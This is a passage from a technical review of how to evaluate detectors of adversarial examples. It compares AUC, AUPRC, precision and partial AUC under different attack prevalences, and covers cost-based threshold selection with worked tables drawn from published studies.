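If the AUC had changed markedly with the ratio, the likely explanations would have been too few examples, a detector score that depends on the other examples in the batch, or an error in the code.

Repeating the draw with new random numbers helps identify chance variation, because a chance difference will shrink or change sign with more repeats. To test for batch dependence, the researcher can score the same input in two test sets with different ratios. The input's OC-score should be the same in both if the model and reference set are the same.

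If the scores agree but the AUC still changes, the program is probably computing the AUC incorrectly. For example, it might save time by using only ten thresholds, placed at evenly spaced percentiles of the whole test set. When clean inputs become more common, most of the thresholds move into the range of clean scores, and the approximate area changes even though the true area does not.

Some errors affect every ratio equally, so this experiment would miss them. Suppose a program counts each tie as a win for the adversarial example instead of half a win. If a tenth of all pairs tie, the AUC comes out 0.05 too high whether the ratio is 1 or 10. This is a real risk with the OC-score because it can take only 21 values on phoneme.

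### Pooling scores across folds

How researchers combine results across folds can make the AUC depend on class proportions even when each fold's own AUC does not. They can average the folds' AUCs, or pool the scores from all folds and compute one AUC. Pooling also compares adversarial examples from one fold with clean inputs from another, which a different model scored.

Suppose that in fold 1 every clean input scores 2 and every adversarial example scores 6, while in fold 2, with a different model, the scores are 8 and 12. The AUC is 1 in each fold. But when we pool the scores, the adversarial examples from fold 1 lose to the clean inputs from fold 2. The effect depends on how the classes are spread over the folds:

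| Adversarial, fold 1 | Clean, fold 1 | Adversarial, fold 2 | Clean, fold 2 | Average AUC | Pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 1 | 0.99 |

All three rows have 100 adversarial examples and 100 clean inputs in total.

Parker, Günter and Bedo, in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* (2007), found a systematic form of this problem in research on gene activity, where datasets are often small. Many classifiers learn the class proportions of their training data, so they give higher scores when positives were common in it. If a fold happens to contain few positives, more of them remain for training, and the classifier gives high scores to a fold made up mostly of negatives. The opposite happens in a fold with many positives, so pooling the scores from both folds lowers the AUC.

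The effect is easiest to see when each fold contains a single example. With ten positives and ten negatives whose features carry no information, the classifier can only score a test example by the share of positives in its training data. Holding out a positive leaves nine positives among the 19 training examples, for a score of 0.47, while holding out a negative leaves ten, for a score of 0.53. Every negative therefore scores higher than every positive, and the pooled AUC is 0 instead of 0.5.

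Parker and colleagues simulated datasets with no real difference between the classes, using ten folds, and sometimes got pooled AUCs below 0.3. Averaging the folds' AUCs gave about 0.5, the correct value. The usual remedy, dividing each class as evenly as possible among the folds, reduced the bias but did not remove it, because a fold of three examples, for example, cannot contain equal numbers from two classes. On some simulated data, pooling reversed the ranking of two classifiers.

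They recommend averaging AUCs across folds. When pooling is unavoidable, as with single-example folds, they suggest randomly dropping one or two training examples per fold so that every training set has the same class counts. They also describe a milder bias that pulls pooled AUCs towards 0.5 because models trained on different folds score inputs on slightly different scales.

The OC-score learns only from clean inputs, so the proportion of adversarial examples in a training set cannot affect it. Its scale could still vary between folds, but Devos and colleagues averaged the AUCs in their main experiment, and in the ratio experiment every test set at a given ratio had the same class counts. Pooling bias is a greater risk for detectors trained on both classes, such as Grosse and colleagues' classifier with an extra output class.

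### A test that could fail

To address Webb and Ting's concern, an experiment has to let the adversarial class change along with its prevalence. The 2023 version supplies suitable figures. Two of its four attacks look for the smallest change that alters the prediction, which usually leaves the model with low confidence in its wrong answer. The other two produce wrong answers with high confidence. For XGBoost ensembles, the average AUCs were:

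| Detector | Low-confidence attacks | High-confidence attacks |
|---|---|---|
| OC-score | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Ambiguity | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Local outlier factor, an anomaly detector | 0.52 | 0.69 |

We can use these figures to imagine a quiet period followed by a surge of high-confidence attacks. The counts are invented, and the overall AUCs are averages weighted by each attack's share:

| Period | Clean inputs | Low-confidence attacks | High-confidence attacks | Prevalence | AUC of ambiguity | AUC of OC-score |
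|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 9,900 | 90 | 10 | 1% | 0.945 | 0.943 |
| Surge | 9,000 | 100 | 900 | 10% | 0.665 | 0.967 |

In the quiet period the two detectors perform almost equally well. In the surge, the AUC of ambiguity falls by 0.28, while that of the OC-score rises slightly. An experiment that changed only the ratio and kept the attacks in equal shares would have missed this drop, because ambiguity's AUC would have stayed at about 0.81 throughout.

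Devos and colleagues could have run a version of this test in 2022, because they had adversarial examples of three sizes. Using more of the larger ones as prevalence rose would have exposed ambiguity's weakness on the phoneme dataset. The OC-score would probably have passed, since its AUC was similar for all three sizes. That similarity is better evidence than the ratio experiment that its AUC will not drop in use.

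A laboratory test of this kind depends on the researcher's guess about how attacks change with prevalence. Comparing two periods of real use avoids this guess, provided prevalence differed substantially between them. The operator should score the inputs from both periods with the same frozen versions of the protected model and the detector, since a change to either could alter the scores.

The labels must also be collected independently of the detector. If staff examine only flagged inputs, they will never find the adversarial examples with low scores, and the AUC will look too high in both periods. Examining a random sample avoids this but takes a lot of work when attacks are rare. At a prevalence of 1%, staff would have to check about 23,000 inputs to find 230 adversarial examples.

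With labelled samples, the operator can compare each class's scores between the two periods. Plotting the full distributions is safer than comparing only the AUCs, because changes in the two classes can cancel out. If the AUC has fallen, swapping one class at a time between the periods helps show which class changed. The change is in the adversarial class if the surge's adversarial examples also give a low AUC against the quiet period's clean inputs, while the quiet period's adversarial examples still give a high AUC against the surge's clean inputs.

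To find how much of that change comes from the attack mix, the operator measures the AUC against each attack during the surge, then weights the average by each attack's share in the quiet period. Suppose the AUC during the surge is 0.620 overall, with 0.98 against low-confidence attacks and 0.58 against high-confidence ones. With the quiet period's shares of 90% and 10%, the average is 0.940, close to the original 0.945, so the change in mix accounts for most of the fall.

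The remaining difference of 0.005 understates the drop in AUC against the high-confidence attacks, because they make up only a tenth of the quiet mix. The AUC against them fell from 0.63 to 0.58, and they were 90% of all adversarial examples during the surge. Weighting both periods by the surge's shares instead leaves a difference of 0.045. It is therefore better to compare the AUC for each attack as well.

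Even then, the quiet period had only ten high-confidence attacks, so the 0.63 has a standard error of about 0.095. A fall of 0.05 could easily be chance, and the operator would need a longer quiet period to find out. Reweighting to the quiet mix also drops any attack that first appears during the surge, so the operator has to report that attack's AUC separately.

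## Precision, AUPRC and the claim that AUC misleads when attacks are rare

Precision, the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial, falls as attacks become rarer, even if the detector, the attacks and the clean inputs all stay the same. The ROC curve does not reflect this drop, because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are. Critics of AUC therefore recommend AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, whenever one class is rare. They are right that AUC does not measure precision, but it doesn't follow that rare attacks inflate AUC or that AUPRC is better for choosing between detectors.

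### How precision depends on prevalence

Precision is TP / (TP + FP). As shares of all inputs, TP is π × TPR and FP is (1 − π) × FPR, so

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

The number of true alarms per false alarm has a simpler form:

TP / FP = π/(1 − π) × TPR/FPR.

TPR/FPR depends on the detector and its threshold, while π/(1 − π) depends only on how common attacks are. With a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05, TPR/FPR is 19. The operator then gets 19 true alarms for every false one if half of all inputs are adversarial, but about 53 false alarms for every true one if one in a thousand is.

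Suppose this detector gives only two scores, high and low. Its ROC curve then consists of two straight lines that meet at an FPR of 0.05 and a TPR of 0.95, and its AUC is 0.95 at every prevalence. The other measures change:

| Prevalence | Clean inputs per adversarial example | Precision | F1 | Average precision | Average precision of a random detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.5 |
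| 9.1% | 10 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.091 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.019 | 0.037 | 0.018 | 0.001 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, so it falls when precision does. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) reports a strong correlation between F-scores and prevalence.

Average precision is a common estimate of AUPRC. It is the sum, over thresholds from highest to lowest, of the precision at each threshold times the increase in TPR since the previous one. At a prevalence of 1%, flagging only the inputs with the high score gives a TPR of 0.95 and a precision of 0.161. Flagging everything adds the last 0.05 of TPR, at a precision of 0.01. The average precision is therefore 0.95 × 0.161 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.15.

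A random detector flags the same share of both classes at any threshold, so its TPR and FPR are equal and cancel in the precision formula. Its precision is therefore the prevalence π at every threshold, and its AUPRC is also π. An AUPRC of 0.15 is far below the random level of 0.5 for a balanced test set, but it is 15 times the random level when 1% of inputs are adversarial.

Accuracy usually changes with prevalence, but it stays at 0.95 for this detector because the detector happens to classify 95% of each class correctly. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) includes a similar example, with a classifier that gets 60% of each class right. Its accuracy is 0.6 on both a balanced and an unbalanced dataset, but its precision drops from 0.6 to 0.33.

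### The base-rate argument

Around 2000, the security researcher Stefan Axelsson applied the argument to intrusion detection systems, which monitor computers or networks for signs of an attack. He argued that when intrusions are rare, such a system is limited much more by how well it suppresses false alarms than by how well it recognises intrusions.

Suppose a system logs a million records a day, 20 of them from an intrusion. A detector that catches all 20 with an FPR of one in a thousand also raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only 2% of its alarms are true. For two thirds of the alarms to be true, the FPR has to be about one in 100,000.

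The detector in the table shows the same pattern. At a prevalence of 0.1%, raising its TPR from 0.95 to a perfect 1 would increase precision only from 1.9% to 2.0%. Cutting its FPR from 0.05 to 0.005 would increase precision to 16%. In general, half of all alarms are true when

FPR = TPR × π/(1 − π),

which is just under 0.1% in this case.

Medical researchers make the same argument. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software for detecting early abnormal growths in the oesophagus, warns that a low FPR can still produce a prohibitive number of false alarms. It adds that even balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, may make the software look more useful than it is. Balanced accuracy does not depend on prevalence, so it has the same limitation as AUC.

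### High AUCs with many false alarms

Saito and Rehmsmeier made the best-known case against relying on ROC curves when positives are rare. They simulated classifiers of different quality by drawing scores for 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives, and repeated this 1,000 times. The ROC curves were the same for both class ratios.

One classifier had an AUC of 0.8. At the threshold where it found 500 of the positives, it also flagged 160 of the 1,000 negatives, an FPR of 16%, so about three quarters of its flags were correct. With 10,000 negatives, the same point on the ROC curve gave 1,600 false positives, and only about a quarter of the flags were correct. A viewer may think an FPR of 16% is tolerable without considering the number of negatives. Saito and Rehmsmeier conclude that the ROC plot can mislead viewers because of "an intuitive but wrong interpretation of specificity".

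At a prevalence of about 2.6%, the two-score detector above would have an AUC of 0.95 but an average precision of only 0.32, and roughly one flag in three would be correct. AUC measures how well the scores separate the classes, while average precision also reflects how rare the positives are. In *Metrics Reloaded*, a guide to choosing metrics for biomedical image analysis, Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022) warn that common metrics often fail to reflect the underlying biomedical problem. They list class imbalance among the properties that should guide the choice.

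A study of real patients gives a more complicated picture. Ventura, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, used the records of 17,018 people admitted to Brazilian hospitals with COVID-19 to predict who would need dialysis, which 9.5% of them did. The AUC was 0.93 whichever cutoff they applied to the predicted probability, but precision and recall varied a great deal:

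| Cutoff | Precision | Recall (TPR) | Specificity (1 − FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

With the default cutoff of 0.5, the model missed nearly two thirds of the patients who needed dialysis, but with a cutoff of 0.1 it found 84% of them. Ventura and colleagues present the misses as a weakness that the high AUC concealed, but much of the problem is the choice of cutoff. False alarms outnumbered true ones only at cutoffs of 0.3 and below.

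They also describe the model's precision-recall curve for dialysis as close to random because it approaches the diagonal of the plot. A random model's curve is a horizontal line at the prevalence, here 0.095. A precision of 0.40 at a recall of 0.84 is about four times that.

The study does support the paper's main conclusion that AUC alone is not enough to judge a model for clinical use. A hospital cannot learn from the AUC which cutoff to use or how many patients that cutoff would flag. Precision also depends on prevalence. If only 1% of patients needed dialysis and the cutoff of 0.1 still gave the same TPR and FPR, precision would be about 6%.

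Some users need a guarantee about precision. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) aims to limit the proportion of false positives among detections, and rejects AUC for this reason. A low FPR cannot guarantee this when negatives greatly outnumber positives.

### Does a rare positive class inflate the AUC?

Adding negatives does not raise the expected AUC if the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. This contradicts the stronger criticism that rare positives make the AUC itself too high. *VAE-Inf* (2026), on classification with a rare class, says that the abundant normal samples may dominate the AUC. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls AUC potentially "deceptive" under severe imbalance because a low FPR can still mean many false positives, which is correct but concerns precision.

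Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, tested the effect of class imbalance with simulated scores. Negatives came from a bell curve centred on 0, and positives from bell curves of equal width centred on 0.5, 1 or 1.5, giving three classifiers with AUCs of about 0.64, 0.76 and 0.86. Each test set had 10,000 examples, with 1%, 10% or 50% positives. Over 1,000 repetitions, each classifier's median AUC was the same at all three ratios, but its AUPRC changed drastically.

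Richardson and colleagues' simulation agrees with Saito and Rehmsmeier's, but they interpret it differently. At one point on the ROC curve of another simulated classifier, they found a precision of 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99. Saito and Rehmsmeier would say that the ROC curve fails to show this drop in performance. Richardson and colleagues reply that the classifier's performance on each class has not changed, and that anyone who knows the class ratio can calculate the precision from the TPR and FPR. That calculation works for a point on the curve but not for the AUC, which does not give the TPR or FPR at any threshold.

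Some studies found that the AUC rose as positives became rarer. Richardson and colleagues attribute this to how those studies changed the class ratio. In research on where species live, for example, extending the map adds many places where the species is absent, most of them obviously unsuitable. These new negatives are easier to classify than the old ones, so the distribution of negative scores changes.

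They reproduced the effect with a model that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to its target. Adding or removing negatives at random changed the AUPRC but not the AUC. Adding copies of the lowest-scoring negative raised the AUC and left the AUPRC unchanged.

We can see why with the four adversarial examples and five clean inputs from the hand-worked ROC curve. We can get to 50 clean inputs either by copying each one ten times, as before, or by adding 45 new ones that all score 0.05:

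| Test set | AUC | Average precision | Precision at a threshold of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 5 clean inputs | 0.80 | 0.83 | 67% |
| Each clean input copied ten times | 0.80 | 0.59 | 17% |
| 45 clean inputs added at a score of 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 67% |

The prevalence is about 7% in both of the larger test sets. In one, copying the clean inputs multiplies the false alarms by ten, which lowers precision. In the other, the added clean inputs score below every adversarial example, so they cause no false alarms before the detector has caught all the attacks, but they add correctly ordered pairs, which raises the AUC to 0.98.

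A researcher could raise a detector's AUC a lot by adding clean inputs that are very easy to recognise. An AUC of 0.98 on such a test set might be accurate if real traffic contained the same easy inputs in the same proportion. Otherwise it would be misleading at any class ratio.

### Comparing AUPRCs across test sets

AUPRC is hard to compare between test sets with different prevalences, and dividing it by the prevalence does not solve the problem. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) reports this ratio as a measure of how much better than random a model is. The same two-score detector from the first table has a ratio of 1.9 at a prevalence of 50%, 6.9 at 9.1%, 15 at 1% and 18 at 0.1%. One reason is that AUPRC cannot exceed 1, so even a perfect detector has a ratio of only 2 at a prevalence of 50%.

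Richardson and colleagues also tried subtracting the prevalence and rescaling the AUPRC to run from the random level to the maximum. None of these corrections removed the effect of the class ratio, and the researchers conclude that no simple correction can, because the effect depends on the shape of each classifier's ROC curve. If one detector has an AUPRC of 0.6 on a balanced test set and another has 0.4 on a test set with 1% adversarial examples, these scores therefore don't show which detector is better.

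### When two ROC curves cross

AUC and AUPRC can rank two detectors differently on the same test set. Suppose detectors A and B each give only a high or a low score. A gives the high score to 90% of adversarial examples and 10% of clean inputs, while B gives it to 60% of adversarial examples and 0.1% of clean inputs. The AUC is 0.90 for A and 0.80 for B. Their ROC curves cross at an FPR of about 7%. B catches more attacks at FPRs below that point, and A catches more above it.

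Among 100,000 inputs of which 100 are adversarial, A flags 90 adversarial examples and 9,990 clean inputs. B flags 60 adversarial examples and about 100 clean inputs. The detector with the higher AUC therefore has a precision of 0.9%, compared with 38% for the other. At other prevalences:

| Prevalence | Precision of A | Precision of B | Average precision of A | Average precision of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
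| 50% | 0.90 | 0.998 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 9.1% | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| 1% | 0.083 | 0.86 | 0.076 | 0.52 |
| 0.1% | 0.009 | 0.38 | 0.008 | 0.23 |

B has the higher precision in every row because its TPR is 600 times its FPR, while A's TPR is only nine times its FPR. The difference in precision hardly matters to an operator when half of the inputs are adversarial, and A catches many more attacks. But when one in a thousand is adversarial, A's false alarms may make it unusable.

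The ranking of A and B by average precision reverses between prevalences of 50% and 9.1%. Two research groups that tested them on the same kinds of inputs, but in different proportions, could therefore disagree about which has the higher AUPRC, though they would agree about the AUC. Like AUC, AUPRC measured on a balanced test set can rank the wrong detector higher when attacks are rare in deployment.

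When Saito and Rehmsmeier compared programs that search for microRNA genes, AUC and AUPRC ranked two of them in opposite orders. Their harder test set had 111 genes and 13,444 other sequences, a prevalence of 0.8%. On it, RNAmicro had an AUC of 0.886 and an AUPRC of 0.054, while MiRFinder had an AUC of 0.772 and an AUPRC of 0.106. MiRFinder could find a quarter of the genes with a precision of about 25%. That could make it the better program for a biologist who has to check each candidate in a laboratory, despite its lower AUC.

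MiRFinder's AUC was 0.992 on an easier test set, which used artificially shuffled sequences as negatives. The harder set used candidates from a real genome. The AUC fell when the classes became harder to separate, which is a different change from making one of them rarer.

*Evaluating link prediction* (2025) found many more disagreements between the AUC and AUPRC rankings of methods that predict missing connections in networks. The rankings often differed considerably on test sets with ten negatives per positive, and the paper recommends AUPRC. But the disagreement does not show which measure is right, because that depends on what the ranking is for.

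### How each measure weighs mistakes

McDermott and colleagues show exactly where the two measures differ. Pick an adversarial example at random and use its score as the threshold t. Let FPR(t) be the share of clean inputs flagged at that threshold and F(t) the share of all inputs flagged. Averaging over all adversarial examples gives

AUC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / F(t)].

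AUC weighs every false positive equally. AUPRC divides each false positive's weight by F(t), which is small at high thresholds, so clean inputs with very high scores count more.

In the nine hand-worked scores, a clean input ranks just above an adversarial example twice, once near the top of the list (0.70 and 0.60) and once lower down (0.40 and 0.35). By Beam's rule, swapping either pair raises the AUC from 0.80 to 0.85. Swapping the upper pair raises the average precision from 0.83 to 0.89, but swapping the lower pair raises it only to 0.85. McDermott and colleagues prove that correcting a pair near the top always raises AUPRC more than correcting one lower down.

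They conclude that the choice between the measures should depend on which mistakes matter, and that a rare class is not enough to decide it. They recommend AUC for comparing models with no particular use in mind, and also when missing a positive is very serious, as in cancer screening. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are much worse than missed positives, as when a company can afford to test only the most promising drug candidates. Su, Yuan and Zhu (2013), in *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction*, similarly argue that average precision may be more appropriate when the early part of the ROC curve is of interest.

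An operator who would be badly harmed by a single missed attack might therefore choose detector A over detector B even at a prevalence of 0.1%. A misses 10 of every 100 attacks, while B misses 40. A also raises about 9,900 more false alarms, which might be acceptable if checking an input is automatic and takes few resources.

When attacks are rare, false alarms are often the larger problem because there are many more clean inputs to flag by mistake. This makes the inputs ranked most likely to be attacks more important, which is probably why the advice to use AUPRC for rare classes is popular. The advice works when the operator can check only a limited number of alarms, but fails when missed attacks matter more.

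AUPRC can also favour groups in which positives are more common. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with 5% and 1% positives. At each step of one experiment, they shuffled the scores slightly in 15 random ways and kept the version with the best overall AUC or AUPRC. Selecting by AUC improved the ranking in both groups, but selecting by AUPRC improved it in the 5% group and worsened it in the 1% group. On four real datasets, the results were mixed when the groups had similar prevalences, but AUPRC favoured the higher-prevalence group more as the gap widened.

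The same could happen with a detector that protects two services, one of which gets most of the attacks. Choosing a detector by its overall AUPRC would tend to favour improvements on that service, and attackers could then move to the other one.

In their literature review, McDermott and colleagues counted 424 papers that call AUPRC better for rare classes. Of these, 167 cite nothing in support, and another 135 cite only papers that never make the claim. The most common misattribution, in 144 papers, is to a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich. They argue that precision-recall *curves* can be more informative than ROC curves when one class is rare, but they do not recommend comparing models by the area under the precision-recall curve. An operator can read the precision at a chosen recall from the curve but not from the area.

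### Hand's objection

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure…*, argue that AUC judges different classifiers by different standards. This objection has nothing to do with rare classes.

They first convert each classifier's scores to probabilities, so that, for example, 90% of the inputs assigned a probability of 0.9 are positive. The right probability threshold should then depend only on the problem, for example on how harmful a missed attack is compared with a false alarm. If nobody knows the threshold yet, we can average a classifier's performance over the values we consider likely. It would be irrational to consider 0.9 a likely threshold for one classifier but not for another.

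But AUC does amount to such an average. If we draw the threshold at random from a classifier's own scores, the expected accuracy is

(1 − π)²/2 + π²/2 + 2π(1 − π) × AUC.

When two classifiers are ranked by AUC at the same class proportions, each has its own distribution of thresholds, because the thresholds follow the distribution of its scores. Hand and Anagnostopoulos liken this to comparing classifiers by error rate while giving each a different threshold. Hand had earlier made the same argument in terms of costs, saying that using AUC means assuming a different relative cost of errors for each classifier.

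Flach, José Hernández-Orallo and Cèsar Ferri replied in 2011 that Hand's cost argument covers only the best threshold for each cost. They showed that AUC also measures expected loss if the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen input and the cost is drawn independently, with the same distributions for every classifier. The disagreement is partly about whether ranks or probabilities must stay the same across classifiers. Thresholds chosen this way have the same distribution of ranks for every classifier, but Hand and Anagnostopoulos object that the probabilities at those ranks differ. The pairwise interpretation of AUC doesn't involve a threshold.

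Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept that AUC is coherent in one situation. If an operator has the resources to investigate only a fixed proportion of inputs, such as the top 1%, the threshold has to differ between classifiers. If that proportion is not yet known, it is reasonable to average over the possible values. But AUC treats every proportion from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which they consider seldom if ever appropriate.

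Many detectors of adversarial examples don't fit the assumption that everyone should use the same probability threshold. The OC-score is a count of leaves rather than a probability, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far limit the FPR by setting their thresholds at a percentile of clean scores. Operators who do the same will, with good reason, use different probability thresholds for different detectors.

The objection about unrealistic proportions is harder to answer. A randomly drawn threshold flags half of all inputs on average, so at a prevalence of 1%, the formula above gives an expected accuracy of 50% for a random detector and only 51% for a perfect one. AUC also gives FPRs between 50% and 51% as much weight as those between 0% and 1%, although few operators could use a detector that flagged half of their clean inputs.

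## How to report a detector when the rate of attack is unknown

If a paper gives a detector's TPR and FPR at a usable threshold, an operator can calculate the precision or the expected cost for any plausible rate of attack. Neither rate changes with π as long as the distributions of attacks and clean inputs stay the same. An operator can't calculate the precision or expected cost from the AUC alone, yet some recent papers report little else.

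### What recent papers report

Han and colleagues evaluate their detector, PID, mainly by AUC. PID checks one model's label against a second model. On CIFAR-10, its AUC averages 0.9929 over ten attack settings when the protected model has ordinary training. They suggest choosing the threshold for a fixed FPR, such as 5%, but their main results do not include the TPR at that FPR.

The AUC does limit how low that TPR can be. To the left of an FPR of f, the ROC curve is never higher than TPR(f), and to the right it is never higher than 1. The AUC is therefore at most f × TPR(f) + (1 − f), which rearranges to

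TPR(f) ≥ 1 − (1 − AUC)/f.

A detector with an AUC of 0.9929 must have a TPR of at least 86% at an FPR of 5%, but its TPR could be as low as 29% at an FPR of 1%. At an FPR below 0.71%, it might catch no attacks at all. PID may do far better than these minimums, but we can't tell from the AUC.

The papers that give results at a threshold use FPRs that are high for rare attacks. *RTD-Guard*, for example, uses 10%, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far use 5%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, even an FPR of 5% produces roughly 50 false alarms for every true one.

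The ratio of adversarial to clean test examples varies within papers as well as between them. When Han and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the weaker version of PGD produced only about 360 adversarial examples from 7,400 attempts, while other attacks produced thousands. A table that lists AUCs without these counts makes the results look equally reliable.

Devos and colleagues add a plot of detection rate against coverage, which they define as the share of clean inputs that the detector accepts. Coverage is 1 − FPR, so the plot is the ROC curve reflected from left to right. It contains no new information, but it makes the loss to legitimate users easier to see. At 95% coverage, the model refuses to make a prediction for one clean input in 20.

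In nearly all of these plots, the OC-score had a higher detection rate than its competitors at every coverage. That is stronger evidence than a higher AUC, because the curves don't cross and the OC-score is therefore better at any rate of attack. The plots require no assumption about π, although each curve is an average over three sizes of attack, which amounts to assuming that the three are equally common.

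### Accuracy of the whole system

A detector protects another model, and the operator cares about how well the two work together. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa et al., 2025) measures this for a detector that looks for inconsistencies between the layers of an image classifier. Small auxiliary networks try to reconstruct the features of earlier layers from those of the last layer, and large errors concentrated in a few layers suggest an attack. The detector also transforms the image slightly and checks whether the classifier's output changes unusually much compared with its intermediate features. Yun and colleagues fit the detector on clean images only, so they never have to assume a rate of attack.

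They report two accuracies for the combined system. The first is the share of clean images that the classifier labels correctly and the detector accepts. The second is the share of altered images that the detector flags or the classifier labels correctly. Moitra, Kim and Panda (2022) had already reported equivalent measures in *Adversarial Detection without Model Information*: the share of clean inputs handled correctly and the share of adversarial inputs that fooled the classifier and escaped detection.

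On CIFAR-10, the classifier alone labelled 92.49% of clean images correctly. With the detector's threshold set for an FPR of 5%, the results were:

| Attack | Altered images labelled correctly without the detector | TPR | Clean accuracy of the system | Robust accuracy of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (fast gradient sign method) | 25.75% | 84.84% | 88.71% | 90.80% |
| PGD | 0% | 99.27% | 88.70% | 99.27% |
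| Carlini-Wagner | 47.17% | 90.46% | 88.63% | 96.14% |
| AutoAttack, a combination of attacks | 0% | 88.86% | 88.70% | 88.86% |

PGD fooled the classifier every time, so the system's robust accuracy against it equals the detector's TPR. The Carlini-Wagner attack failed on 47.17% of the images, and these failures raise the robust accuracy, 96.14%, above the TPR. The detector caught (96.14 − 47.17)/(100 − 47.17), or 93%, of the Carlini-Wagner images that fooled the classifier.

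Clean accuracy fell by 3.8 points rather than 5 because the classifier would have mislabelled some of the flagged clean images anyway, so rejecting those did not lower accuracy.

Neither accuracy depends on π, but their weighted average does:

overall accuracy = (1 − π) × clean accuracy + π × robust accuracy.

Without the detector, accuracy is 92.49% on clean inputs and 0% on inputs attacked with PGD. With the detector, it is 88.70% on clean inputs and 99.27% on attacked ones. The detector therefore raises overall accuracy only if more than about 3.7% of inputs are attacks. If one input in a thousand is an attack, the detector lowers overall accuracy from 92.40% to 88.71%.

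That comparison treats rejecting a good image and being fooled by an attack as equally bad, which few operators would accept. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the detector is worth using if being fooled does at least 38 times as much harm as rejecting a clean image that the classifier would have labelled correctly. The ratio of harms might be lower than 38 for a photo-sorting service and far higher for a system that controls access to a building.

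The calculation also depends on attackers not knowing about the detector. When Yun and colleagues ran a version of PGD designed to fool the classifier and lower the detector's score at the same time, robust accuracy fell to between 20.72% and 23.39%. If the classifier alone would still be fooled every time, the detector prevents far fewer errors for the same loss of clean accuracy. For the detector to be worth using, being fooled would have to be roughly 160 to 200 times as harmful as rejecting an image, instead of 38 times. Combining the detector with an adversarially trained classifier kept robust accuracy at about 93% against this attack.

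Results at several thresholds also let readers check the AUC. Yun and colleagues report an AUC of 0.9999 against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Their analysis of the whole system uses the same dataset and type of classifier, but gives a TPR against AutoAttack of 88.86% at an FPR of 5% and 93.87% at an FPR of 50%. An ROC curve through the points reported in that analysis can have an area of at most 0.962, so the two results must come from different set-ups, or one of them is wrong.

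### TPR at a low FPR, and partial AUC

The most direct alternative to AUC is the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 1% or 0.1%. Computing it requires no assumption about π, but choosing a useful FPR requires a rough idea of how rare attacks are and how many false alarms the operator can handle. An operator with a million clean inputs a day would get 10,000 false alarms a day at an FPR of 1% and 1,000 at 0.1%. Reporting the TPR at several FPRs lets operators with different amounts of traffic use the same paper's results.

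Partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve from an FPR of 0 up to some limit, so it covers a range of FPRs instead of a single point. Dividing it by the limit gives the average TPR over that range. In the previous section, detector A (a TPR of 0.9 at an FPR of 10%) had a higher AUC than detector B (0.6 at 0.1%). But up to an FPR of 1%, the average TPR is 0.57 for B and 0.045 for A.

Readers need to know the FPR limit to interpret a partial AUC. A random detector's TPR averages 0.005 over FPRs from 0 to 1%, so A's 0.045 is better than chance, even though a full AUC of 0.045 would be far worse than chance. A partial AUC also weights all FPRs below the limit equally. If an operator can tolerate an FPR of only 0.1%, nine tenths of the weight in a partial AUC with a limit of 1% goes to thresholds that the operator can't use.

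### Choosing a threshold by cost

To choose a threshold, an operator has to weigh false alarms against missed attacks. Let c_F be the cost of a false alarm and c_M the cost of a missed attack. The expected cost per input is

(1 − π) × c_F × FPR + π × c_M × (1 − TPR).

Suppose the operator lowers the threshold slightly, which raises the FPR by ΔF and the TPR by ΔT. The extra false alarms cost (1 − π) × c_F × ΔF, and catching more attacks saves π × c_M × ΔT. The change is worth making as long as the saving is larger, that is, when

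ΔT/ΔF > (1 − π)/π × c_F/c_M.

The left-hand side is the slope of the ROC curve. A typical curve is steep at first and then flattens out, so the operator should keep lowering the threshold until the slope has fallen to the value on the right. If the slope is below that value from the start, flagging nothing has the lowest expected cost. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, give the same slope as the condition for two classifiers to have equal expected costs. When both errors have equal costs, this slope reduces to the ratio of negatives to positives that Flach uses for accuracy.

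A measured curve usually consists of a few points, so we compare the slopes between them. Against FGSM, the detector by Yun and colleagues had a TPR of 57.67% at an FPR of 1%, 86.79% at 5%, 95.42% at 10% and 97.75% at 15%. The slopes of the segments, starting from an FPR of 0, are about 58, 7.3, 1.7 and 0.5.

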